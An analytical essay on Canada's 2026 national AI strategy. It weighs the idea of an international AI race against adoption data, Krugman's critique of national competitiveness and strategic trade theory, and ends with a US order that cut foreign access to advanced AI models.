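# Canadian AI policy, the idea of an AI race, and its critics

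## Which AI race is meant, and where Canada stands

Governments often describe the development of artificial intelligence as a race between countries. This "race framing" influences arguments about public spending, regulation and defence in the United States, the European Union and China. It has also taken hold in Canada, where it is an odd fit. Canada is a middle power, with real influence but without the scale of the United States or China, and it is much stronger in some areas of AI than in others.

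Canada is strongest in research. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, whose ideas underlie today's systems, built careers at Canadian universities. Three national institutes continue this research: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, in Edmonton. Canada also has Cohere, a Toronto company that trains its own large language models and sells them mainly to businesses and governments. More than 83 percent of the country's electricity comes from renewable or other low-emission sources, and its cold climate makes data centres cheaper to cool.

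Canada mostly lacks size and customers. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), better known as AI for All, acknowledges the gaps. Factories abroad make almost all of the graphics chips that AI runs on. Foreign companies own and control most of Canada's AI compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models. The grid is clean but has little power available today for large-scale AI data centres. The strategy cites an estimate that Canada's commercial sector will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. The partnerships the government was finalising for Canadian-controlled capacity had proposed 0.85 gigawatts by that date. By the strategy's count, only 12 percent of Canadian businesses use AI.

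Whether that adds up to a country that is ahead or behind depends on which race one has in mind.

### Four contests under one name

"Nations that lead in AI will increasingly shape global markets," the Government of Canada wrote in the strategy, adding that they will also shape technical standards and the balance of power. Leading could refer to building the most capable models, military use, selling AI products, or adoption, which is the use of AI by businesses, governments and individuals. An argument that holds for one of these can fail for another.

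The race to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, gets most of the attention. The competitors are companies more than countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States are ahead, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek are trying to catch up. Winning could mean having the best model for a few months, a position that has passed between companies many times. It could also mean being first to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, and using it to stay ahead permanently. Only a permanent lead would leave a single winner, and experts disagree about whether anyone could hold one.

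Canada is a minor entrant in this contest, though its government presents it as a more important one. The strategy credits the country with "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world". Prime Minister Mark Carney went further in his launch speech, published by his office as *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*, and called Canada one of only four countries with a large language model. That count is too low on any ordinary meaning of the term, since the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates all have companies or institutes that trained their own. The word "frontier" also doesn't describe Cohere very well if it means the most capable models of the day. Cohere has concentrated on models that a bank or a ministry can run on its own machines rather than on competing for first place, which may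 be the better business for a company of its size.

Armed forces, by contrast, compete to get better intelligence, targeting, drones or cyber operations from AI than their opponents do. The United States and China are the main rivals, and Russia, Israel, Ukraine and others are building their own systems. Military advantage is relative, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and in that respect the word "race" fits better here than for other kinds of AI competition. But there is no finishing line, rivals can copy or counter a system, and allies can share an advantage. Canada takes part as an ally, through NATO and through NORAD, the air-defence command it shares with the United States. Its government has said that AI investments in priority sectors will favour "dual-use" applications, those with both civilian and military uses.

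Selling AI products is ordinary commerce by comparison. Firms compete for customers in chips, cloud services, models and applications, and several can do well at once. A leading chip factory or cloud business costs so much that only a few can survive, whereas the market for applications, such as software for law firms or farmers, has room for thousands. Governments care where these firms employ people and pay taxes. This concern is usually called competitiveness, meaning a country's ability to sell, attract investment and keep firms and talent against foreign rivals, though economists dispute whether the word makes sense for whole countries. The Canadian strategy has a chapter on growing national champions, which are domestic companies that a government backs to compete abroad.

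Canada is a respectable but not a large seller of AI. The government counts more than 3,500 firms that develop AI, which have together raised more than C$37 billion in venture capital, and 150,000 jobs directly associated with AI. Carney's claim that AI contributed $140 billion to the economy over the past decade deserves some suspicion, because the strategy gives $140 billion as the contribution of the entire digital sector, which employs about 800,000 people. The more serious complaint, also in the strategy, is that "too much Canadian innovation is captured and scaled elsewhere."

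Canada depends on foreign suppliers for compute, cloud services and data storage, and Carney also warned in his speech that outsiders could gain access to Canadian data or use AI as a weapon against the country, much as states already use payment systems and supply chains. His government's answer is sovereign AI, meaning infrastructure and models under a country's own legal and practical control. A country can want control over the systems its hospitals run on without wanting to beat anyone, and it can have that control with models that are far from the best. This goal is easily confused with winning the race because both involve the same chips and data centres.

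Adoption looks least like a race, because every country could reach a high rate of use at once. A bakery in Hamburg that plans its deliveries with AI does no harm to a bakery in Halifax. Exporters are a partial exception, since a German machine-tool maker that uses AI well may undercut a Canadian one. Winning, if the word applies, would mean higher productivity and better public services at home.

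A lead in building models doesn't carry over to using them, either. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, prepared for the G7 countries, gives official AI adoption rates for 2025 of 20.5 percent of firms in the United Kingdom, 12.2 percent in Canada and 9.25 percent in the United States. A year earlier, Canada had the lowest rate in the G7, at 6.1 percent, just below the United States at 6.2 percent. The ranking is not very reliable, because national surveys differ in method and use has grown quickly since 2025. Still, the United States, which has the leading model companies, was not clearly ahead in using their products.

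The Canadian government has staked more on adoption than on any of the other three contests. Its strategy is based on the claim that Canadians will benefit from AI mainly by using it, and it sets a target for 60 percent of businesses to adopt it by 2034.

### How far behind is Canada in using AI?

The strategy's figures show Canada lagging in AI adoption, training and trust. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, 12 percent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services. Among small and medium-sized firms, the Government of Canada puts the rate at about 8 percent, against 26 percent in Germany, 18 percent in France and 29 to 42 percent in the leading Nordic countries. A study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy, and 42nd on trust in AI systems. In Canada, 24 percent of people said they had received any AI training.

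The government's 12 percent figure was out of date a week after the strategy came out. On 11 June 2026, Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) put the rate at 19.2 percent, based on an April and May survey answered by 9,251 businesses. The same question had produced 12.2 percent in 2025 and 6.1 percent in 2024, so use tripled in two years. To meet the government's target, it would have to triple again by 2034, rather than grow fivefold as the 12 percent figure had implied.

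The two numbers in the comparison with Germany probably don't measure the same thing. According to the strategy, small and medium-sized firms make up 99 percent of Canadian businesses. If 8 percent of them used AI, and every large firm did too, the rate for all businesses would be just under 9 percent, not 12. The 8 percent must therefore come from a different survey or definition than the 12 percent. The department's own G7 blueprint gives about 12.5 percent for smaller Canadian companies.

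The German figure covers all firms with at least ten staff, including large ones. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026), a research note that uses the EU's harmonised statistics, gives that rate as 25.97 percent for 2025, and 23.06 percent for firms with 10 to 49 staff. The strategy's top Nordic figure seems to have the same origin, since The Brussels Times, in *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, reported 42 percent for all Danish firms of ten or more. The gap between smaller Canadian firms, at 12.5 percent, and smaller German ones, at 23 percent, is about ten points instead of eighteen. Canada was still well behind Germany in 2025, but by less than its government thinks. Even this comparison is rough, because the Canadian survey includes businesses with as few as one employee.

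Estimates of AI use depend most on how the question is worded. The Diversity Institute's *Bridging the AI skills gap in small and medium-sized organizations in Canada* (2026) collects estimates for smaller Canadian firms that range from 12.2 percent to 71 percent. The low figure is from Statistics Canada, which asks about AI used to produce goods or deliver services, and the high one is from Microsoft, which counted a much wider range of tools. In a 2024 survey by the Business Development Bank of Canada, a federal lender, 39 percent of smaller firms said they used AI. The share rose to 66 percent when the bank gave examples, so many owners evidently use AI without thinking of it as AI.

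The government attributes businesses' limited use of AI to low literacy and low trust, which it calls the "binding constraints". In Statistics Canada's spring 2026 survey, 40 percent of businesses said AI was not relevant to them, while 13.4 percent named cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier and 10.6 percent named cost. The government regards the belief that AI is not relevant as a "translation problem", meaning that owners haven't yet seen an application that suits them. That must be true of some owners, and poor literacy could well be the cause. But the rate of use was 42.3 percent in information and cultural industries, 9.2 percent in construction and 4.5 percent in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting. A roofer who sees no use for AI in roofing may be right. To the extent that such owners are right, a low national rate reflects the kinds of businesses a country has, and a literacy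 campaign won't raise it much.

The next survey, in the summer, found that about a quarter of businesses intended to use AI over the following twelve months, up from 14.5 percent a year earlier, according to HRD's *Businesses leaders expect better business conditions, but hiring challenges remain* (2026). *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reported that 52.7 percent had no such plans and described the survey as the last of its kind. Statistics Canada will begin publishing a new set of business statistics on AI in 2027, so the government will probably judge its 60 percent target by a different measure from the one that produced the 12 percent baseline.

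AI use is more common among workers than among businesses. The share of workers who had used generative AI (tools that produce text, images or code) rose from 17 percent in September 2024 to 30 percent in July 2025, according to Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026). *Putting AI to work* (Roach, 2026) reports 35.9 percent for March 2026. The business and worker figures are compatible because a business with two thousand employees counts once in the business figure and two thousand times in the worker figure. Some of these workers are presumably also using tools that their employers never reported.

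These adoption rates, and rankings based on them, don't measure benefit. Global News, in *'Not a magic wand'* (2026), reported a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which 23 percent of Canadian businesses that use AI said their costs had fallen. Lower costs are only one possible gain, and many of these firms started using AI recently. Even so, a country could reach 60 percent adoption and gain little from it.

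### The people in charge, and how they got here

Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, is Canada's Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. He still held the post in December 2026, when Global News reported that he and Carney were promoting a "global technology stability board" to other governments (*AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). He works through Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department, which published the strategy. The federal Canadian AI Safety Institute studies the risks of advanced AI and evaluates models. LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, researches AI systems that would be safe by design.

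In 2017 the federal government funded the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, usually described as the world's first national AI strategy. The strategy focused mostly on research and the three institutes. In June 2022 the government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA, which Parliament never passed. The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024. In May 2025 Carney made Solomon the country's first AI minister, and that October Solomon's department held a 30-day public consultation it called a national sprint. The government published AI for All on 4 June 2026, and Carney launched it at a Toronto hospital.

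## How talk of a race enters government policy

Race framing can enter policy without anyone arguing that a race exists. For example, a government might publish a ranking in which its country does badly. Officials then say the country is falling behind, set a date for closing the gap, and ask for advice from people who know how to close it. By that point, suggesting that the gap be left alone is awkward. Governments also do these things for reasons unrelated to any race, so the steps alone don't prove that the framing had an effect.

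### From a ranking to a policy

The Government of Canada had several rankings to choose from when it wrote its strategy, AI for All, and it included both flattering and unflattering ones. Canada came 44th of 47 for AI training and literacy, 15th in the world for individual use of AI, at 37 percent, and 5th for venture capital in AI, with $3.1 billion invested in 2025. A ministry that thinks in terms of a race might publish only the rankings that help its case, which a researcher could show by comparing the rankings officials had with the ones they published. If race framing influenced the Canadian strategy, it did so by making a ranking seem necessary, even though a shortage of AI training is just as much of a problem whatever the country's rank.

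The government sums up the country's position as "lagging in adoption", which assumes that a lower rate is a loss. That would be true if Canadian firms were losing sales to rivals that use AI, or missing gains they could have at home. The government partly checked this, whereas one guided only by the idea of a race would try to close the gap without checking. It cites a forecast that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year, which is a reason to want adoption whatever the rate in Germany. But by its count, 78 percent of the firms that don't use AI see no use for it, and it didn't check how many of them are right.

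The effect of the race framing on deadlines is easier to test. If the framing matters, officials will choose dates based on what they expect a rival to have done by then, or skip steps they would normally take. Canada's main dates are 2031, for a public supercomputer and up to 250,000 new jobs, and 2034, for its business adoption target. The government ties neither date to a rival, and a target eight years away does not suggest a race. The 30 days that Solomon's department allowed for its "national sprint" are more likely to reflect the framing.

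Once officials have decided that the country must catch up, they are likely to ask how to do so rather than whether to, and to consult people who build or sell AI. Showing that talk of a race caused this would require comparing the questions and participants with those of a consultation on a similar subject that nobody called a race. In a well-known American example, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that the United States was not ready for Chinese competition. It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the commission as full of industry insiders. Its membership is weak evidence about the effect of the race framing, because such people might have asked for more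 AI spending in any case.

The loss of options is the most serious of these effects and the hardest to observe, because proposals that nobody made leave no record. *Have Strategists Drunk the “AI Race” Kool-Aid?* (Rogers, 2019) warned that policy built on the assumption of a race could narrow the choices available. Good evidence would be an option that officials were seriously considering and then dropped, citing the race. Another sign is political backlash against people who raise such an option. When US senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reported. The option was still open to him, but it had become politically risky.

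### How common is race language?

Two projects have tried to measure race language, both using news articles rather than government documents. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched 7.9 million articles that 325 US news sources published between 2012 and 2020. In the 125,567 that mentioned AI, they looked for words such as "arms race", "rivalry", "Sputnik" or "strategic advantage" close to a mention of AI. They ran similar searches for language that presented AI as killer robots, the end of work or an economic gold rush.

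Competition was the most common of the four frames, with 1,702 uses. It was used 728 times in 2020 alone, about as often as the other three combined. But that was only 1.3 percent of that year's AI articles, and the share had peaked in 2015. Race language became more common mainly because AI coverage grew. More than 95 percent of articles used none of the four frames, and many were plain financial reporting.

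Much of what the search found had little to do with countries. Imbrie and colleagues counted contests between companies as well as governments, and their most frequent source was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. PR Newswire and two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, accounted for about 30 percent of all uses of the competition frame. Many of these were presumably companies saying they were ahead of their competitors.

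The search also missed a lot because it required the competitive word to fall within 20 characters of the mention of AI, which is three or four words at most. For *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021), human annotators read about 19,000 articles to help train software to recognise race language. By the paper's counts, 942 of 14,072 articles about AI contained it, or 6.7 percent. That is about five times the rate from the keyword search, though the two samples of articles differ.

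The examples show how hard it is to decide what counts as race framing. "A great power rivalry focusing on technological supremacy" counts when the subject is AI. A sentence about the US-China trade war making China stronger doesn't count because it isn't about AI, and a description of a company "besieged" by the US government doesn't because only one side is acting. But the annotators also marked as race framing a remark that Amazon was far ahead of everybody else in machine learning and a report on robots losing points in a robotics competition, though neither describes a contest between countries.

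The annotators agreed on 97 percent of articles and 87 percent of paragraphs. The figure for paragraphs is less reassuring than it sounds, because only about 7 percent of them contained a frame, and two people marking 7 percent at random would also agree about 87 percent of the time. But the labels can't have been random, because the software learned to predict them. It found 87 percent of the paragraphs that contained a frame, and 76 percent of the paragraphs it flagged did contain one, which gives an F1 score (a combined measure on which 1 is perfect) of 0.81.

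That test used only articles in which people had already found race language. At the earlier task of finding such articles, the versions with the best F1 scores caught about a quarter of them. The software was therefore not ready for its intended use, showing analysts in near real time whether governments and companies were becoming more competitive. A current language model could probably detect race language much better, and could also search budgets and ministers' speeches, where such language is more directly connected to policy.

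### Does it matter whether the race is real?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of talking about one. Their concerns included developers cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater risk of conflict. Talk alone can contribute to both. A government that wrongly believes its rival is speeding up AI development may relax its own precautions, and the rival then sees it moving faster and has a reason to do the same.

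By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was arguing, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the story of a US-China race for lasting dominance is false as well as harmful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that only the West promotes the strong version of the story. On this view, the real race to build human-level AI is between companies, most of them American. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also concludes that only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence.

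China's plans give this argument some support. Transformer reported that China's AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of its national AI strategy, doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The country's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Beijing also hasn't pooled the country's compute, which a state project to build superintelligence would presumably require.

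Other evidence suggests that China does want to lead in advanced AI. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build human-level AI, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 includes a cautious line about exploring ways to develop it. Chinese labs spend far less than American ones, as critics of the race story point out, but low spending is poor evidence of low ambition when a country is short of capital and advanced chips, partly because of US export controls. At a congressional hearing, Representative John Moolenaar cited a $2.5 billion chip-smuggling case as a sign of how badly China wants the hardware, according to AEI, a conservative think tank. He concluded that the United States must keep "a decisive lead in the AI race".

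There is little sign of a Chinese state sprint to superintelligence, so "fiction" is a fair word for it. The word is too strong for competition over AI in general, which both governments plainly engage in. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), by Stefka Schmid and three co-authors, describes something in between. According to PEASEC, the Darmstadt research group to which two of the four belong, the paper found that governments mix economic and security aims with a desire for status. Governments rarely take the openings that exist for cooperation across borders. In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, a German summary covering China, the United States and the EU, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) propose replacing "arms race" with "geopolitical innovation race". Although the new term still describes a race, it is more accurate because most of the activity is research and commerce.

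Talk of an AI race could also cause one. Essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Cambridge, 2026) describe this as a bigger danger than the idea's inaccuracy, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan in July 2025. The plan's first line said that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules, Transformer reported. One remark proves little about Chinese policy. But if talk of a race does push China to race, evidence that it isn't racing goes out of date, and the critics' case weakens each time Washington acts on the idea.

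### Who benefits from the story

Technology companies promoted the race story early and persistently. Transformer's account draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper its reporter wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors while answering questions about a privacy scandal. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, in support of requests that included faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules.

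In at least some cases, government spending rose after talk of a race. The Pentagon's request for AI funding grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over the same period, Palantir and Scale AI, whose chief executives had both called for more military AI to keep up with China, won large defence contracts. The companies had a motive to make these calls, but their contracts don't show that they persuaded anyone, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to worry after China published its 2017 plan.

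Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that their background conversations with President Biden's senior staff always came back to China, and that the staff calculated every move to keep China from winning the AI race. These conversations are better evidence of what officials believed than speeches are, because officials have less reason to perform in private. The idea of a race seems to have reached the people making decisions, and the October 2022 controls on chip exports to China are the policy most likely to have resulted from it.

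President Trump's advisers kept the idea of an AI race but changed the policy. David Sacks, his AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, selling chips abroad helps, and Nvidia made the same argument while lobbying against export controls. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted tighter controls in order to win the same race. The idea of a race can be used to justify both restricting chip sales and expanding them, so it doesn't determine policy on its own. It does influence which arguments count, so a proposal with no bearing on beating China starts at a disadvantage. Samm Sacks, who is not related to David Sacks, calls it an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

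Few people who study the subject are complete outsiders. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. One of them is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published *Contending Frames*. Several people with ties to the centre later worked on the export controls.

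The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, suggests that talk of an AI arms race could win American companies support from many governments hoping to keep up. Canada partly fits this description. Its government expects the largest cloud companies, most of which are American, to supply much of the compute that Canadian businesses will need by 2030, and says it will welcome their investment where Canadians benefit. These companies therefore stand to gain from Canadian fears of falling behind, though the fears could easily have arisen without them.

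### How Canada's wording changed

In 2017 Canada's government wanted to lead in AI research and feared losing researchers. By April 2024 it was worried about hardware instead. Justin Trudeau's government announced C$2.4 billion for AI, most of it for compute, and presented the money as a way to secure Canada's existing advantage. Solomon changed the emphasis again in his first speeches as minister in 2025, promising to focus less on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits.

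*AI for All*, published a year later, emphasizes trust and sovereignty and never calls AI a race. "Trust is the north star of this strategy," the government wrote on the first page of its argument. The American plan, by contrast, is titled *Winning the AI Race*, and *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs describes the US government as treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor.

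The government still talks about leading, however. It plans for Canada to have a "world-leading" supercomputer and hold "a global leadership position" in five sectors, from health to robotics. It also says that Canada must have the most competitive investment landscape in the world, a position only one country can hold.

The government's vocabulary changed more than its reasoning about trust. It argues that people won't use AI they don't trust, so trust is valuable because it speeds up adoption. It writes that a Canada that protects its people "can move faster, not slower, in the AI era". Someone who thought of AI as a race could accept this whole argument. The argument may well hold for many safeguards, since a hospital will buy an AI system sooner if someone has tested it. But a safeguard could also make people safer and slow adoption, and the strategy gives no indication of whether the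 government would then choose safety or faster adoption.

Sovereignty is a bigger change, because the worry is that Canada depends on foreign suppliers, rather than where it ranks. The remedies also differ. In February 2026 Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, through which they intend to use common AI models and share digital infrastructure. Countries that saw each other as rivals in a race would be unlikely to do that, although two countries that felt they were losing to the United States and China might.

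Some of the older reasoning about competition now also appears under the heading of sovereignty. The government lists support for "globally competitive Canadian champions" as a way to safeguard sovereignty, and says these companies should "project Canadian strength outward". A hospital in Winnipeg gains little from its Canadian supplier's sales in Singapore, except that a larger company may be more likely to survive.

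### Tariffs and productivity

Canada's government might have made most of these choices without any talk of a race. The United States put tariffs on Canadian goods in early 2025, and Canada's productivity growth had already been weak for many years. Either could explain why the government suddenly wants more AI, and more of it under its own control.

If tariffs were the cause, we would expect the policy to aim for less dependence on the United States and to have begun in 2025. The strategy matches the first expectation well. Solomon's foreword describes Canadian sovereignty as "deeply challenged", and the government says the country is over-exposed to foreign economic and political powers. It plans to use federal purchasing to favour Canadian suppliers. It also reports 20 new economic and defence partnerships in the past year, 11 of which cover AI, and mentions trade talks with India and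 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

The tariffs can't have started the policy, because the 2024 package came before them and already included plans for a "sovereign" compute strategy. They probably explain why sovereignty went from the name of one programme to a theme of the whole strategy, and why the government looked for partners in Europe and Asia.

Weak productivity best explains the emphasis on adoption. A government worried about productivity would try to get AI into ordinary businesses even if it had no rival, and it wouldn't mind much who had built the AI. The Canadian government is offering $500 million in financing through the Business Development Bank to smaller firms that want to use AI, and another $500 million through regional agencies for adoption and commercialisation. It expects the resulting gains in labour productivity to help raise GDP by 3 percent.

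Productivity is a weaker reason to buy shares in AI companies. The government plans a $500 million fund that will sometimes buy them, and says that Canada must adopt policies like those of France, Japan and the United States. Its other reasons include keeping companies from moving to the United States and letting Canadians share in the profits. But other countries' policies are a reason for Canada to do the same only if it is competing with them for the companies, or if the policies have worked there. The government presents no results from any of the three countries.

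## Do countries compete in AI as companies do?

Whether Canada has to match what France or Japan does for its AI companies depends on whether countries compete with each other as companies do. In the early 1990s, many politicians assumed they did. President Clinton described each nation as "like a big corporation competing in the global marketplace". The trade economist Paul Krugman (1994), in *Competitiveness*, called this flatly wrong. His argument is still the main economic reason to doubt that a country can lose an AI race.

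### Krugman's argument

A company that can't pay its workers, suppliers and lenders goes out of business, but a country doesn't, so there is no obvious point at which a country has lost. Krugman considered the trade balance as a test and rejected it. Mexico ran large trade surpluses in the 1980s because it had to pay interest on its debts and nobody would lend it more, and it went into deficit after 1990 because investors had regained confidence. A Canadian deficit in AI services would be just as hard to interpret. It could mean that Canadian AI firms were failing, or that Canadian banks and hospitals were buying useful services from abroad.

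Companies in the same market are also almost pure rivals. Hardly any of Coca-Cola's sales go to people who work for Pepsi, so when one company gains, the other tends to lose. Countries sell competing products too, but they are also each other's customers and suppliers. Krugman argued that when Japan becomes more productive, the main result is higher wages there, and that other countries are at least as likely to gain as to lose.

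Krugman accepted that a country could in principle lose from trade. If it had to keep cutting its export prices to sell abroad, its people could produce more every year and still get poorer, because their exports would buy fewer imports. To see whether this had happened to the United States, he compared growth in output per hour with growth in purchasing power per hour, which values exports by the imports they pay for. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour grew by 1.85 percent a year and purchasing power per hour by 1.87 percent. From 1973 to 1990, when Americans worried a great deal about Japan, the rates were 0.73 and 0.65 percent. Slower productivity growth at home explained 91 percent of the slowdown in purchasing power. Krugman reported similar results for Europe and Japan.

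If he was right, Canada should care a lot about how productive AI makes Canadians and much less about who built it. Suppose an engineering firm in Calgary pays an American company $50,000 a year for AI and saves $200,000 in staff time. The fee leaves the country and the other $150,000 stays. Canada would gain more if a Canadian company supplied the same product at the same price, but the extra gain would mainly be the profit in the $50,000. Importing AI would make Canada poorer only if the price of AI rose faster than the price of what Canada sells. So far, the price of any given level of AI ability has fallen steeply.

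Krugman's figures are more than thirty years old, and they describe an economy that exported only 10 percent of what it made. Canada's exports equal roughly a third of its GDP, so a fall in their value would hurt the country more. Krugman conceded that countries are rivals for status and power, so his argument doesn't cover military uses of AI.

Krugman thought the false idea that nations compete could do harm by encouraging wasteful subsidies, trade wars and bad policy in areas that have little to do with trade. One of his examples was research funding that favoured manufacturers because they export, when the bigger problem was slow productivity growth in services. Canada's government may be making a milder version of this mistake. Three of its five priority sectors (energy and natural resources, agriculture, and manufacturing) are heavy exporters, and construction and retail are not on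 the list. The government also writes of "productivity gains that strengthen Canadian competitiveness", which Krugman would have considered backwards, since productivity is what makes people better off.

That may just be loose wording. *The ‘dangerous obsession’ with cost competitiveness* argues that policymakers never understood "competitiveness" quite as Krugman assumed, and that he exaggerated its connection with protectionism. ITIF (2011), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation policy, objected more strongly, arguing that refusing to believe in a race is a sure sign of losing it. It cited its own ranking, which placed the United States last of 40 countries and regions for improvement in innovation competitiveness over the previous decade. Fifteen years later, the United States has the leading AI companies, so the ranking was a poor guide to what came next.

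### When a subsidy can pay

Krugman's argument is weakest in industries with room for only a few firms. Lester Thurow, one of the writers he had criticised, titled his reply "Microchips, Not Potato Chips" because he thought some industries were worth more to a country than others. That view has respectable theoretical support in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1985), which showed that an export subsidy can make a country richer where a few firms share a market and prices stay above costs. The subsidy helps the domestic firm take sales and profits from its foreign rival.

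Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, explained the idea with an example in which Boeing and Airbus could each build a new airliner for export, but the market is big enough for only one. The numbers are profits above a normal return on capital.

| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing builds** | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

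Boeing has a head start. Once it commits to building, Airbus would lose 5 by following, so Airbus stays out and Boeing makes 100. Suppose instead that before Boeing commits, Europe promises Airbus 10 if it builds, whatever Boeing does. Airbus will now earn 5 if Boeing also builds and 110 if it doesn't, so it builds in either case. Boeing expects to lose 5 if it builds too, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, including the 10 from European taxpayers, and Europe is 100 better off at America's expense.

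All of this depends on Airbus having the market to itself. If the US government had promised Boeing 10 as well, both companies would build. Each would earn 5 after a subsidy of 10, leaving each country 5 worse off than if it had built nothing. Europe would do just as badly if Boeing stayed out and a third company, say a Chinese one backed by its own government, entered instead.

In this example, the United States has no reason to match a European subsidy, because it would lose 5 by doing so. It does have a reason if both companies can make money. In *Strategic Trade Policy* (Spencer and Brander 2008), each company earns its country 25 without subsidies. If only Europe subsidises, Europe gets 35 and the United States gets 5. If the United States subsidises too, both get 10. The United States therefore responds, and both countries end up with less than half of what they had without subsidies.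 This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does what is best for itself and both are worse off. The airlines pay less for their planes.

The numbers in these examples are invented, and they exaggerate the gain from subsidising. The 1985 model gives a better idea of its size under simple assumptions. Suppose two companies have equal costs, and the price starts 12 above cost and falls by 1 with every unit either exports. Without subsidies, each company exports 4 units at a margin of 4, which earns its country 16. If only one government subsidises, its best subsidy is 3 per unit. Its company then exports 6 units and the rival 3, at a margin of 3 before the subsidy, so the subsidising country gets 18, an eighth more than without subsidies, and the other gets 9. If each government chooses the subsidy that is best for it given the other's, each country gets about 11.5, over a quarter less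 than without subsidies.

Subsidies can be the wrong policy. Spencer and Brander point out that when companies compete by setting prices rather than quantities, the best policy is typically a tax on exports. The tax commits the domestic company to a higher price, its rival raises its price in response, and both earn more. AI companies compete on both price and quality, so it isn't obvious which version of the theory applies to them.

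Frontier AI has some of the features the theory requires, because few companies can afford to train it. But a Canadian subsidy would come too late to keep rivals out, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already committed to building it. The market also has more than two companies, and Chinese firms release models that anyone can download and run, which makes it hard to charge much for any but the best models. Krugman argued in 1987 that when a market has room for four or five firms, competition passes a subsidy on to foreign customers as lower prices. Canadian businesses are among those customers. When other governments subsidise AI, a country that mostly buys it gets part of the benefit without paying for the subsidy.

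The case for supporting Cohere is stronger than the case for starting a new frontier lab, because banks and ministries that want to run models on their own machines may trust few other suppliers. But the government would need to know how many other suppliers they trust, how those suppliers would respond, and how the money and people would otherwise have been used. For example, a subsidised data centre in Quebec competes with aluminium smelters for limited hydro power. Krugman doubted that governments could know enough about one industry, let alone all the others. In another article, he complained that people who see trade as a struggle use strategic theory to support their view rather than to understand trade.

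### When the supplier can cut you off

None of these models allows for a supplier that refuses to sell. On 12 June 2026, eight days after Canada published its strategy, Anthropic took its newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Trump administration ordered it to prevent foreign nationals from using them. Gillies (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*, called the order Washington's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models. Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept the situation and not "build out and diversify". Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, wrote that the ban shocked the technology industry. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave a new model a limited release, only in the United States.

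The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) had described this kind of power seven years earlier in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argued that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. Businesses build the hubs to save money, but the state with legal authority over a hub can then use it against others. It can watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers. The United States and its allies can do both with SWIFT as long as they agree.

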